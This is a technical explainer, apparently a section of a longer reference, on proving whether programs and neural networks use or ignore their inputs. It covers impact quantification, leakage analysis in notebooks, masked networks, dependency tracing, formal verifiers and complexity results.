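| Urban and Müller's analysis | english, science | no |

To make their own analysis sound for such programs, Urban and Müller suggest counting every variable in a loop condition as used. A more precise option is to do this only for loops that a separate analysis can't prove will stop.

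### From used or unused to how much

An input that affects a result can have far more or far less weight than the programmer intended. Mazzucato and colleagues extend the method to compute two of the measures from the landing-alarm example. *Outcomes* is the number of different outputs that an input can produce, and *Range* is the gap between the highest and lowest of those outputs.

Trying every combination of inputs is rarely practical, so the analysis starts from the outputs. The user divides all possible outputs into *buckets*, and the analysis works backwards from each bucket to the set of input combinations that could lead to it. To measure the impact of one input, the analysis removes that input from every set and checks which sets then overlap. If two sets overlap, changing that input alone may move the output from one bucket to the other.

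The landing alarm computes a coefficient by adding the speed to the absolute value of the angle. The risk is 0 if the coefficient is below 2 and 3 if it is above 5. Otherwise, the risk is the coefficient rounded down, minus 2. With one bucket for each risk level, the backward analysis gives these sets:

| Risk | Inputs that lead to it (angle, speed) | Speeds left after removing angle | Angles left after removing speed |
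|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | (−4, 1), (−4, 2), (−4, 3) | 1, 2, 3 | −4 |

In the third column, the set for risk 3 overlaps with each of the others, but those three don't overlap with one another. At most two sets overlap at once, so Outcomes for angle is 2. Risks 0 and 3 are the overlapping pair furthest apart, so Range is 3. In the last column, the sets for risks 0, 1 and 2 all overlap, so Outcomes for speed is 3 and Range is 2. All four figures are exact.

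The analysis makes one backward pass per bucket, however many inputs the program has. Mazzucato and colleagues compare it with an earlier method from security research. If adapted to this task, that method would need exponentially more computation as the number of inputs grew.

### Why the bound is never too low

Suppose that varying one input, with the others fixed at some setting s, can really produce m different outputs. The proof for Outcomes shows that the analysis reports at least m, provided that three conditions hold:

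- The buckets cover every possible output, so each of the m outputs is in some bucket.
- Different outputs are in different buckets, so the m outputs occupy m buckets.
- The backward pass never loses an input that leads to a bucket, so each of the m sets contains the input that produced its output.

These m inputs differ only in the input under study. Once the analysis removes that input, all m sets contain s, so they overlap and the analysis counts all of them. Extra inputs included by a backward pass can create false overlaps, but these only raise the count. The argument for Range is similar, because the reported gap spans all the overlapping buckets.

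The second condition can't hold when the output varies continuously, because there are infinitely many outputs and only finitely many buckets. In that case, Outcomes counts the buckets an input can reach, so its value depends on the bucket width the user chooses.

False overlaps can also make the result useless. Mazzucato and colleagues analysed the landing alarm for angles from −4 to 4 and speeds from 1 to 3. Their tool describes sets of inputs with convex shapes, which have no holes or dents. Large angles on either side of 0 are dangerous, so a convex shape that includes both sides must also include the safe angles between them. The tool gave angle and speed the same score on both measures. When they analysed negative and positive angles separately, angle scored higher than speed on both.

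### Results on other programs

*Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, linked high public debt to low growth, and supporters of austerity often cited it. Critics later found several errors in its calculations. For countries with debt between 60% and 90% of national income, the paper averaged growth within each country and then across countries. Norway had only one observation in this category, a growth rate of 10.2%, so that observation counted as much as another country's whole record and raised the overall average from 2.7% to 3.4%.

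Mazzucato and colleagues rebuilt a simplified version with one observation for Norway, three each for Portugal and the US, and four for the UK. They allowed growth rates from −20% to 20% and used buckets one percentage point wide. Their tool ranked Norway's observation first, without needing the actual growth figures.

They also tested a program that ChatGPT wrote during an OpenAI demonstration to calculate one person's share of the cost of a holiday. It divides the cost of the accommodation by the number of friends and adds the price of a flight. A third program counts how many times a loop runs before it stops. The table compares the reported Range for these three programs with the exact value, which follows from each program's formula and input limits.

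| Program | Input | Reported Range | Exact Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth | Norway's observation | 10 | 10 |
| | each Portuguese observation | 5 | 3.3 |
| | each US observation | 3 | 3.3 |
| | each UK observation | 2 | 2.5 |
| Holiday cost | flight price | 1,709 | 874 |
| | accommodation | 1,099 | 750 |
| | number of friends | 999 | 800 |
| Loop rounds | x | 499 | unlimited |
| | y | 99 | 102 |

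The tool identifies the most important input in all three programs. But in the holiday program, it ranks accommodation above the number of friends, even though the number of friends has the larger effect. Even sound bounds can give the wrong ranking if they are looser for some inputs than for others.

A more serious problem is that four of the reported figures are below the exact values, which should be impossible for a sound bound. For the last one, with x = 0, the loop runs for 103 rounds if y = 0 and for 1 round if y = 51, a difference of 102. The counts for Outcomes also seem too low by one in places. For the landing alarm with negative angles only, the paper gives 3 for angle and 2 for speed, but its own formula gives 4 and 3.

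The choice of buckets can also break the guarantee. In the holiday program, the last bucket ends at €1,900, but the stated input limits allow a cost of €1,920. These problems don't affect the theorem, but they mean the prototype's figures shouldn't serve as certificates, though they are useful for comparing inputs.

The tool correctly calculated that x has 2.5 times the impact of y in a program that computes 5x + 2y by repeated addition. It failed on a program from a software verification competition because the backward pass couldn't represent the loop precisely enough.

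### Keeping test data out of training

Developers judge a model on test data that it hasn't seen. If information about the test data reaches the training process, the model's score can be too high, and the model may do worse in real use. This is called *data leakage*, and it can happen even if no test row appears in the training set.

Suppose a program rescales incomes so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The training rows are 20, 40 and 60, and the test rows are 30 and 100. If the program rescales all five together, the training value 60 becomes (60 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.5. If the test value 100 were 50 instead, the training value 60 would become 1, so the rescaled training data depends on a test row. Splitting the data first and rescaling each part separately removes this dependence.

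*Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, presents an analysis that can prove the absence of leakage before the model is trained. Urban explains that there is no leakage if changing any single input row may affect the training data or the test data, but not both. This is a usage claim that treats each row as an input. For each table, the analysis determines which input rows could have influenced it. If no row could have influenced both the training data and the test data, there is no leakage.

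As written, the definition also rules out the common practice of rescaling test rows with the minimum and maximum of the training rows, because a training row then affects both parts. The practice is harmless because no information flows from the test data into training. Anyone who gets a warning under this definition therefore needs to check which way the information flows.

Much data-science code is in notebooks, which are divided into blocks of code called cells that users can run in any order. *A Static Analysis Framework for Data Science Notebooks* identifies this as a major source of unexpected behaviour. In the income example, suppose one cell rescales the full table and another splits it into two copies. Rescaling first causes a leak, but splitting first is safe because the later rescaling doesn't change the copies. An analysis must therefore consider the order in which users run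 the cells as well as their order on the page. Negrini and colleagues do this by building a graph of the operations on tables across all the cells in the order of execution, as *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) describes.

Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković built their leakage analysis into NBLyzer, a tool for analysing notebooks, and evaluated its speed and precision on 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) presents another detector, which looks for three kinds of leakage: preprocessing that uses test data, rows that appear in both the training and test sets, and repeated use of the same test data to choose between models. To check the detector's accuracy, one author labelled 100 notebooks by hand, and a second gave an opinion wherever the labels and the detector's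 results differed.

Repeated use of a test set can inflate a model's score even if the test data never enters the training code. If a developer tries 50 models on one test set and keeps the best, its score will probably be too high, because some models do well by luck. Comparing the rows behind the training and test sets can't detect this, because the information passes through the developer's choice. The relevant claim is about the read count, that the experiment uses the test set only once, for a final score.

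### Linear logic for experiments

Linear logic, with its exactly-once rule, can express limits of this kind. Papoulias (2025), in *DeepLL*, applies it to the code of machine-learning experiments. The main example is a training phase that calls a model in one of two ways, depending on a setting. Papoulias represents the current point in the program and permission to call the model as resources, and each step of the program as a rule that replaces some resources with others:

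- The main program (e) can start training (t).
- Training (t) and permission to call the model (m) together lead to a call of the first kind (f₁) or the second (f₂).
- Either call leads back to the main program (e).

The rules are marked with !, so a proof can apply them any number of times. An experiment that starts with e and m can get back to e. The first rule replaces e with t, the second replaces t and m with f₁, and the third replaces f₁ with e. A similar proof covers f₂, so training can finish whichever call the program makes. The call uses up m, so only e remains, and a second round of training would stop at t unless the experiment started with another m. With k copies of m, these rules allow at most k model calls.

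The same approach could catch repeated testing by treating the test set as a resource that an experiment can use only once. Papoulias gives the separation of training, validation and test data as a main motivation, but the worked proof covers only the order of steps and the model calls. Papoulias does not test the approach on real experiments, and leaves for future work the fuller version of the logic, which would also track nested function calls.

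## Counting uses from a network's wiring

The simplest certificate for a network comes from its wiring, the record of which values each unit reads. We can draw the wiring as a graph, with an arrow from each value to every unit that reads it. If no path of arrows leads from an input to an output, that input can't affect that output. This is because a unit with no path from the input reads only values that also have no path from the input, so, layer by layer, none of these values can change when the input does. The argument doesn't depend on the weights, so it holds before and after training, and even if someone tampers with the weights.

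Wiring can prove that a network ignores an input, because an input with no path to the output can't affect it. But a path doesn't prove that the network uses the input, since x3 in the test network has a path to the output and still has no effect on it.

### Counting paths with masks

A *mask* is a table of 0s and 1s with a row for each unit and a column for each value it might read. A 1 marks a connection. Multiplying the masks of successive layers as matrices gives the number of paths from each input to each output.

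*MADE* (Germain, Gregor and colleagues, 2015) uses masks to build a network that estimates how probable a data record is. For a record of D values, output d gives the probability of value d, given values 1 to d − 1. Output d must not depend on value d. Otherwise, the network could learn to copy every value to its output and give every possible record a probability of 1, although the probabilities of all records have to add up to 1.

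To prevent this, each hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the outputs) gets a number m from 1 to D − 1. Input d may connect to the unit only if d ≤ m, and the unit may connect to output d′ only if m < d′. A path from input d to output d′ therefore requires d ≤ m < d′, so d must come before d′.

With three inputs and three hidden units numbered 1, 2 and 2, the masks and their product are:

```
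output mask     hidden mask     paths
  0 0 0           1 0 0         0 0 0
  1 0 0     ×     1 1 0    =    1 0 0
  1 1 1           1 1 0         3 2 0
```

The last row of the product shows that output 3 has three paths from x1, two from x2 and none from x3. The zeros on and above the diagonal are the certificate that no output depends on the input at its own position or a later one.

Germain and colleagues extend the rule to deeper networks by numbering the units in every layer. Each unit may take input only from units with the same number or a lower one. The numbers therefore never decrease along a path, and the last hidden unit's number must still be below d′, so the proof works for any depth.

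Earlier deep networks of this type needed about D times as much computation as an ordinary network to evaluate one record, while MADE needs a single pass. The design is still in use. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), a paper on particle detector data, describes a MADE block and gives the same reason for masking.

Such a certificate applies to one set of masks. Germain and colleagues also train networks on many different orders of the inputs and average the results. In the order 1, 2, 3, the output for x1 uses no inputs, but in the reverse order it can use x2 and x3, so the certificate for one order doesn't apply to the average. The graph must also include every operation. If a designer adds a step to the example that divides each hidden unit by the average of its layer, output 2 gains a path from x2, and the masks no longer describe the whole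 network.

For the test network, the four ReLU units give the following product:

```
output mask     hidden mask     paths
                  1 0 1
  1 1 1 1   ×     1 0 1    =    2 0 4
                  0 0 1
                  0 0 1
```

The direct connection from x2 to the output adds one more path, so the totals for x1, x2 and x3 are 2, 1 and 4, which match the read counts found by hand. Using the absolute values of the weights instead of 1s would give the Fuzz labels.

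In a deeper network, the number of paths from an input to an output is the number of times that input would appear in the fully written-out formula. This number quickly becomes enormous. With ten fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 units, every input has 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ paths to every output. These counts don't help to compare inputs because they are all the same, and the only informative entry in a table of such counts is 0.

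Language models rely on the same kind of certificate. In an attention layer, each position in a text can read other positions. Most models that write text use *causal* attention, where a position can read itself and earlier positions but gives every later position a weight of 0. For three positions and two layers, the paths are:

```
first layer     second layer    paths
  1 0 0           1 0 0         1 0 0
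  1 1 0     ×     1 1 0    =    2 1 0
  1 1 1           1 1 1         3 2 1
```

The zeros above the diagonal remain no matter how many layers the model has. This proves, for example, that the model's prediction after token 5 doesn't depend on token 6 or anything later. Unlike in MADE, the diagonal contains 1s, because each position predicts the next token and can safely use its own token to do so.

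### Tracing inputs through code

Drawing the graph of a long program by hand is slow and error-prone. *Automatic sparsity detection* finds the possible connections by running the program on sets of input numbers. People usually use it to calculate derivatives faster, because a program can skip the derivative of an output with respect to any input that the output doesn't depend on.

Hill and Dalle (2025), in *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger*, present a fast tool of this kind for Julia, a language for scientific computing. The method itself is at least twenty years old. Input j starts with the set {j}, and an operation such as addition or multiplication returns all the members of its arguments' sets. In the test network:

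1. x1 + x3 and −x1 − x3 both get the set {1, 3}, and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
2. ReLU(x3) and ReLU(−x3) get {3}.
3. 10·x2 gets {2}.
4. The final sum gets {1, 2, 3}.

The result is that N may depend on all three inputs. Like Fuzz labels, the sets have no signs, so the tool can't detect that the x3's cancel. Hill and Dalle point out this weakness, but it does little harm to their application because an unnecessary member of a set only slows the calculation of derivatives. A missing member can make the calculation wrong, so soundness matters as much to them as it does for a usage certificate.

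The sets are quick to compute. Hill and Dalle's largest timing test was a simulation of a chemical reaction with 73,728 inputs and as many outputs, or about 5.4 billion input-output pairs. Their tool took 0.24 seconds to find which pairs might be connected, compared with 7.2 seconds for the previous Julia tool. It ruled out a connection for 99.99% of the pairs.

The tool has two modes. In *global* mode, it uses only the sets, so its answer covers every input value. In *local* mode, it also computes the actual numbers at a chosen point and can drop an input that a ReLU blocks there, so its answer holds only near that point. For ReLU(x − 5) at x = 3, the global set contains x and the local set is empty. Local mode doesn't help with x3 in the test network, because at every point at least one unit passes x3 on and the cancellation happens later.

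The global mode has no actual numbers, so it can't tell which branch of an ordinary if-statement applies. Following only one branch could miss an input that matters in the other, so the tool stops with an error. It handles ReLU by treating it as a function that always passes its input on. A lender's rule of the form "if income exceeds 30,000" would also need a special function, one that combines the sets from the condition and both branches.

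The tool also has a less obvious problem that must be fixed before it can safely certify usage. Hill and Dalle's sets concern derivatives, and the derivative of a rounding function is 0 except at its jumps, so they classify rounding as independent of its argument, even in global mode. If a model rounds an age to the nearest ten years before using it, the tool leaves age out of the set, although going from 24 to 26 changes the rounded value from 20 to 30. This is correct for computing derivatives but unsound for certifying that an input is unused. The fix is to reclassify rounding, and any other operation that jumps, as dependent on its argument.

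Hill and Dalle's tool is also hard to use on neural networks in practice. It doesn't run on graphics processors, and they knew of no similar library for PyTorch or TensorFlow, two of the main frameworks for building networks.

### Why zero gradients are not enough

The gradient lists an output's rate of change with respect to each input, and most machine-learning software can compute it with one command. A rate of change can be 0 at one point and large at another. For example, the gradient of x² is 0 at x = 0, and the gradient of ReLU(x − 5) is 0 everywhere below 5. The common shortcut of computing the gradient at one point and treating every zero as a missing connection can therefore miss connections that exist.

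Sharpe (2025), in *NaN-Propagation*, shows that such zeros are a real problem in engineering. Design optimisation usually starts from a good first guess, and gradients tend to be close to 0 near the best design, so coincidental zeros are more common there than at random points. When Sharpe tested a model of an aircraft wing's weight, with 38 inputs and 37 outputs, at the default starting point of its design program, the gradient method missed dozens of dependencies.

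Using several random points reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. SciML's *API*, the documentation of a Julia package for sparse derivatives, describes a detector that uses five random vectors by default as approximate. A setting of 0 can cause a similar error, because multiplying by 0 hides connections. JuliaDiff's *Advanced features*, a guide to other Julia software for derivatives, therefore advises users not to prepare a calculation with a constant of 0 that may be non-zero later. This matters for any number that a user can adjust, but not for trained weights that never change again.

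Sharpe's alternative uses NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers produce for undefined results such as 0/0. Almost any arithmetic on NaN gives NaN. Sharpe replaces one input at a time with NaN, runs the program and checks which outputs become NaN. This needs one run per input and works on programs whose code isn't available. It detects that x² depends on x even at x = 0. But it also finds a false dependence in x − x, because NaN − NaN is NaN.

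Sharpe calls the result provably conservative but lists ways the method can miss a dependence. A program might replace NaN with an ordinary number, or the dependence might be in a branch that didn't run. In the wing model, one input determines whether the wing has a supporting strut, and the connections differ with and without it. Sharpe suggests repeating the trace whenever such a setting takes a new value and combining the results. This is only a rule of thumb, and it doesn't solve the problem for conditions on continuous values.

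ReLU networks can cause this problem. Suppose a programmer writes ReLU as "if z > 0 then z, else 0". In standard computer arithmetic, NaN > 0 is false, so this ReLU turns NaN into 0. If x1 in the test network is NaN, all the affected units output 0 and the final result is an ordinary number. The trace then wrongly shows that N doesn't depend on x1. It shows the same for x3, which happens to be right. With a ReLU that passes NaN on, the trace correctly includes x1 but wrongly includes x3 too.

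Tracing NaNs through causal attention can show a dependence that doesn't exist. Causal attention gives later positions a weight of 0, but 0 times NaN is NaN. If the program multiplies by these weights instead of skipping the later positions, a NaN in token 6 can reach the output for token 5.

The table compares the three methods on small expressions, assuming a ReLU that passes NaN on.

| Expression and test point | Does it depend on x? | Global index sets | Gradient at the point | NaN trace |
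|---|---|---|---|---|
| x², at 0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ReLU(x − 5), at 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| x − x, at 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| x rounded to a whole number, at 0.2 | yes | no | no | yes |

A method is unsound only if it wrongly answers "no". The gradient method gives three wrong "no" answers. The index sets give one, which reclassifying rounding would correct. The NaN trace gives none here, but it isn't guaranteed to be sound in general, because its results depend on how the program handles NaN and on which branches run.

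### How often a language model can read a token

For the prompt of a language model, a sound count of reads is easy to compute but says very little. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads. A head is a part of an attention layer that makes its own choice of which positions to read. For each new token that the model writes, every head in every layer can read every token of the prompt. That makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible reads per new token. If the reply has 100 tokens, each prompt token is open to

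32 × 32 × 100 = 102,400

direct reads.

Indirect routes add far more. One position can read a prompt token in the first layer, and a later position can read that position in the second. Repeating the causal mask multiplication from the three-position example for 32 layers gives about 10³⁰ routes from a token to a position 100 places later. Counting each head separately would give even more.

The number of direct reads is the same for every token in the prompt, whether the token is a comma or part of a password. This number doubles if the reply is twice as long, even if the extra text has nothing to do with the token. A limit of 102,400 reads therefore doesn't show which parts of the prompt influence the reply.

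Removing connections that the model doesn't use wouldn't help much either. The formula for attention weights gives every permitted position a weight above 0, apart from rounding, so few connections disappear completely. The size of a weight doesn't show how strongly the model uses a position, because later layers can cancel or enlarge an attention head's output. The wiring does prove that a prediction doesn't use the tokens after it. But counting connections can't certify that a reply ignores a document in the prompt.

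### Deriving copying rules from an architecture

Path counts treat all inputs alike, but a designer may want different rules for different kinds of data. For example, a network might be allowed to use a stored memory repeatedly but required to use each new observation exactly once. *From Categorized Neural Architectures to Subexponential Proof Theory* (Ramírez Ovalle, 2026) proposes a way to attach such rules to a network and derive a logic from them.

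The method starts with a network divided into blocks. Each block computes outputs from inputs and trained parameters, and blocks can run one after another or side by side. Every input belongs to a *zone*, which has separate permissions for copying and discarding. Ordinary mathematics lets anyone copy or ignore any value, so the designer has to state which copies and discards are legitimate. The zones can also have an order, with conversions from one zone to another. If a zone has a permission, every zone above it must have it too.

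Ramírez Ovalle's main example has three zones:

| Zone | Data in the example | Copying allowed? | Discarding allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| persistent (p) | stored memory, m | yes | yes |
| relevant (r) | retrieved context, r | yes | no |
| linear (ℓ) | current observation, x | no | no |

Two blocks process these data:

h = σ(W_M·m + W_R·r + W_X·x + b)

y = τ(V_H·h + V_M·m + c)

The W's and V's are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and σ and τ are simple functions such as ReLU. The first block combines all three inputs into a hidden value h. The second combines h with the memory to produce the output y. The memory appears in both blocks, so the network needs a copy of it, which the persistent zone allows. The context and the observation each appear once.

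The permissions then determine the rules of a logic. A statement Γ ⊢ A means that the inputs in the list Γ can produce the output A, and z:A is an input of type A in zone z. The main rules are as follows:

- Identity: z:A ⊢ A.
- Pairing: if Γ ⊢ A and Δ ⊢ B, then Γ, Δ ⊢ A ⊗ B, where A ⊗ B means both outputs together.
- Cut: if Γ ⊢ A and Δ, z:A ⊢ B, then Γ, Δ ⊢ B. In other words, the output of one proof can serve as an input of another.
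- Weakening: if Γ ⊢ B, then Γ, z:A ⊢ B, but only if zone z allows discarding.
- Contraction: if Γ, z:A, z:A ⊢ B, then Γ, z:A ⊢ B, but only if zone z allows copying.

Three further rules unpack pairs and deal with I, the symbol for an empty output.

The proof that the memory can serve two purposes starts with two instances of p:M ⊢ M, where M is the type of the memory. Pairing them gives p:M, p:M ⊢ M ⊗ M, and contraction merges the two inputs to give p:M ⊢ M ⊗ M. Contraction should be impossible for the observation, because it is in the linear zone, which has no contraction rule.

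Ramírez Ovalle's soundness theorem connects the logic back to the network by showing that every proof corresponds to a diagram made only of permitted parts. Each use of weakening becomes a permitted discard, and each use of contraction becomes a permitted copy. The theorem's proof gives the matching piece of diagram for each rule in turn.

A second theorem states that any proof that uses the cut rule can be rewritten without it. This matters because the intermediate steps of a proof without cuts can't contain a hidden copy or discard.

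### What the zone labels guarantee

The cut rule has a gap that undermines both theorems. Let X be the type of the observation. The following proof discards an observation from the linear zone:

1. By identity, ℓ:X ⊢ X.
2. An empty list of inputs can produce the empty output I. The persistent zone allows discarding, so weakening gives p:X ⊢ I.
3. Cut joins these two statements and gives ℓ:X ⊢ I.

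The proof takes the observation as input and outputs nothing. No cut-free proof can reach this conclusion, because the linear zone has no weakening rule and no other rule applies. The example therefore contradicts the theorem that cuts can always be removed. A similar proof copies the observation.

The soundness theorem still holds, but only because its permitted diagrams allow the same detour. They include a step from any zone to the output and another from the output to any zone, so a linear input can move into the persistent zone, where it can be copied or discarded. Standard logics with zones prevent this with a condition that compares the zones involved. Ramírez Ovalle's calculus defines an order on the zones, but none of its rules use it. Using that order to restrict the cut rule, and removing the free moves between zones from the diagrams, would probably fix the problem.

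Even with this repair, the labels wouldn't describe what a trained network does. The theorem that recovers the permissions from the architecture returns the same sets of zones that the designer declared. In the example, the context and the observation are wired identically, since each enters the first block once and appears nowhere else, yet the designer allows only one of them to be copied. The designer also allows the memory to be discarded, although neither block discards it. A different designer could label the same network differently without contradicting its wiring or weights.

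The weights can also make a label misleading. Suppose all the quantities are single numbers, and the first block computes h = ReLU(m + r + w·x). With m = 2, r = 1 and w = 1, observations of 0 and 4 give h = 3 and h = 7. If training sets w to 0, h is 3 for every observation, so x has no effect. The label on x is still "linear", which is supposed to rule out discarding. In this reference's terms, x has a read count of 1 and a dependence of zero, and the label can at best describe the read count.

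The labels also don't cover uses inside a block. If h has 100 hidden units, W_X sends the observation to all of them, so the block reads a "linear" input 100 times. The rules count this as one use because they apply only to copies made between blocks.

Ramírez Ovalle's formal definition is narrower still. It permits only diagrams built from rearrangements, conversions, copies, discards and steps that move data in and out. This leaves out blocks with trained weights, although the paper places the two-block example in this class. The soundness theorem therefore covers how data moves between blocks but not the calculations inside them. The example also uses a setting that normally allows only functions that are linear in the straight-line sense, which excludes ReLU. Both problems look easy to fix by adding the blocks to the definition and allowing a wider class of functions.

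Ramírez Ovalle presents the work as a first step and doesn't claim to describe a full transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The logic has no implication, so it can't express a function as something that a network receives or passes on. Adding implication would need further mathematical structure. Describing a transformer would also need a fuller treatment of non-linear operations. Ramírez Ovalle leaves for later work the study of real architectures whose rules for memory, retrieval or tool use would determine the zones.

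The labels could still be useful as a specification. A designer could declare that a network must read each observation once, and a program could then count the paths between blocks. In the example, the program would find two paths for the memory and one each for the context and the observation, so the wiring meets the declared limits. But the trained network might still ignore the observation, and proving that it does requires analyzing the weights.

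## Proving that a trained network ignores an input

When an input has a path to the output, whether it affects the output depends on the weights. A *verifier* is a program that takes a trained network, including its weights, and tries to prove or refute a statement about the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. The user specifies the region and the outputs that would violate the statement, and the verifier tries either to find an input in the region that produces such an output or to prove that none exists.

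### One question about two copies

Verifiers usually check statements about a single run, such as "the output never exceeds 5". A claim that a network ignores an input compares two runs, so the standard solution is to join two copies of the network into one larger network. The copies share every input except the one under study, which can take a different value in each copy. A final step subtracts one output from the other. The original network ignores the input if this difference is 0 everywhere in the domain.

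For x3 in the test network, the verifier looks for values of x1, x2, x3 and x3′ with

N(x1, x2, x3) ≠ N(x1, x2, x3′).

If it finds such values, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the original network twice. If it proves that no such values exist, that proof certifies the claim.

Because the weights of a trained network rarely cancel exactly, two weaker claims are more useful. The first is that the input never changes the output by more than a tolerance δ, so the verifier looks for a difference larger than δ. The second is that the input never changes the final decision. If a lender approves every applicant whose score is above 0, the verifier looks for a setting where the first copy's score is above 0 and the second copy's is not. The opposite case needs no separate check, because the copies are identical and can swap roles. The second claim could hold even if age affects every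 applicant's score, as long as age never moves a score across 0.

### Bounding and splitting

A verifier can't try every input, so it uses *bound propagation* to compute limits on the output that hold for the whole region. The simplest version uses intervals, as in the analysis of ordinary programs. Suppose all three inputs of the test network lie between −1 and 1. Then x1 + x3 lies between −2 and 2, so each of the first two ReLU units outputs between 0 and 2. The other two units output between 0 and 1, and 10·x2 lies between −10 and 10. Together, these bounds put N between −13 and 13. They allow two copies to differ by up to 26, so they can't show that x3 has no effect.

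Most of this slack arises because intervals don't record that both copies have the same x1 and x2. A better method bounds each ReLU by straight lines and keeps the inputs in the formulas. If z is between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. If z is between −1 and 1, it lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. For the test network, this gives:

1. ReLU(x1 + x3) − ReLU(−x1 − x3) lies between x1 + x3 − 1 and x1 + x3 + 1.
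2. −ReLU(x3) + ReLU(−x3) lies between −x3 − 0.5 and −x3 + 0.5.
3. N therefore lies between x1 + 10·x2 − 1.5 and x1 + 10·x2 + 1.5.

The two copies share x1 and x2, so their outputs can differ by at most 3. The remaining error comes from ReLU units that are active in one part of the region and inactive in another, because no single straight line matches a ReLU on both sides of 0.

*Branch and bound* removes this error by splitting the region. If the bound is too loose, the verifier picks a unit whose state is unknown and treats the two cases, active and inactive, as separate problems. Each case covers fewer inputs, so its bounds are tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved the claim in every part or found a counterexample.

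Suppose it first splits on the sign of x3 in each copy. ReLU(x3) and ReLU(−x3) then become exact, and x1 + x3 has a narrower range. Redrawing the lines for that range reduces the largest possible difference from 3 to 4/3. Splitting on the sign of x1 + x3 as well makes all the units exact. The two sign conditions divide the inputs of a single copy into four regions:

| Sign of x1 + x3 | Sign of x3 | First two terms of N | Next two terms | Slope of x3 |
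|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | x1 + x3 | −x3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| positive | negative | x1 + x3 | −x3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| negative | positive | x1 + x3 | −x3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| negative | negative | x1 + x3 | −x3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The formulas are the same in every row, although different units produce them.

A slope of 0 in every region is enough to prove that x3 has no effect. As x3 changes, the output stays constant within each region, and a ReLU network's output can't jump at the border between two regions, though it could in a network with a rounding step. The four regions cover all real inputs, so the proof isn't limited to values between −1 and 1.

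The table below shows how the bound on the effect of x3 improves when all inputs lie between −1 and 1. The Fuzz bound is 8, which is the Fuzz label (4) multiplied by the largest possible change in x3 (2).

| Method | Largest possible change in N from changing x3 |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 26 |
| Fuzz label | 8 |
| Straight lines | 3 |
| Straight lines, split on the sign of x3 | 4/3 |
| Split on both signs | 0 |

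The amount of computation depends on the number of cases to check. Four units with two states each could have 16 combinations of states, but only four occur here because the units form two opposite pairs. With 100 unrelated units there could be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Verifiers avoid most of them because many units never change state within a region, and because splitting can stop as soon as the bound is good enough. Allowing a tolerance therefore greatly reduces the computation. In the test network, a user who accepts a change of up to 3 needs no splits.

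Much current research concerns which unit to split next. Davis (2026) studies lookahead, where the verifier tries several splits before choosing one, and reports consistent speedups in two verifiers. The trial splits can also produce facts that help later in the proof.

### How hard the question can be

For some networks, no known method can prove that an input is ignored. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) classifies how hard it is to prove that a feature is redundant in models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

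Their definition builds on *sufficient reasons*, which are sets of features that guarantee a prediction when fixed at their current values, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *locally redundant* for a prediction if every sufficient reason for that prediction remains sufficient without it. It is *globally redundant* if this holds for every input the model could receive.

The global definition turns out to be the two-copy question in another form. Bassan and colleagues prove that every feature is either globally redundant or, for at least one input, able to flip the prediction on its own. Their results for the two versions are:

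| Model | Redundant for one given input | Redundant for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Free binary decision diagram (a generalised decision tree) | coNP-complete | polynomial time |
| Single threshold unit | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| ReLU network | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the model. In a decision tree, a feature matters if two leaves give different answers and their conditions conflict on that feature alone. A tree with 1,000 leaves has about 500,000 pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

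For a coNP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof that is easy to check, but a "yes" answer may not. Here, the proof of a "no" is a pair of inputs that differ only in the feature and get different outputs from the network. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest coNP problems, and a fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for all the others. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still.

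A claim about one input can be harder to prove than a claim about all of them. The message filter from earlier, which flags a message if either of two tokens is a forbidden word, shows why. Suppose both tokens are forbidden words. Each token alone is a sufficient reason for the flag, so changing only one of them cannot change the result. But neither token is locally redundant, because removing a token from the reason that contains only that token leaves no sufficient reason for the flag.

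To prove that a feature is locally redundant, a method must show that it is in no minimal sufficient reason for the prediction. With n features, there can be on the order of 2ⁿ/√n of these reasons. By contrast, only one minimal set of features suffices for every input, and the features outside it are exactly the globally redundant ones. A method can find that set by trying to remove each feature once, in any order.

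### A single unit with an unused weight

Even one threshold unit can be hard to analyse. Take a unit that answers "yes" when

3·x1 + 3·x2 + x3 ≥ 3,

where each input is 0 or 1. If x1 and x2 are both 0, the sum is 0 or 1, and the answer is "no" for either value of x3. If at least one of them is 1, the sum is at least 3 without x3, and the answer is "yes". The input x3 has a non-zero weight, yet it never matters.

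The input with a weight of 1 would matter only if the other terms could add up to exactly 2, one short of the threshold. Their weights are 3 and 3, so they can't. Adding a fourth input with a weight of 2 would make the first one matter, because the fourth could bring the sum to 2 by itself. In general, to find out whether an input with a weight of 1 matters, we have to check whether some of the other weights add up to a particular total. This is the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem that Bassan and colleagues use in their hardness proofs for threshold units.

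The domain matters a lot. If x1 and x2 can take any value from 0 to 1, then x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0 give 2.7, and the answer depends on x3. Checking a single unit also becomes easy, because the sum of the other terms can take every value between its minimum and maximum, so only those two totals need computing.

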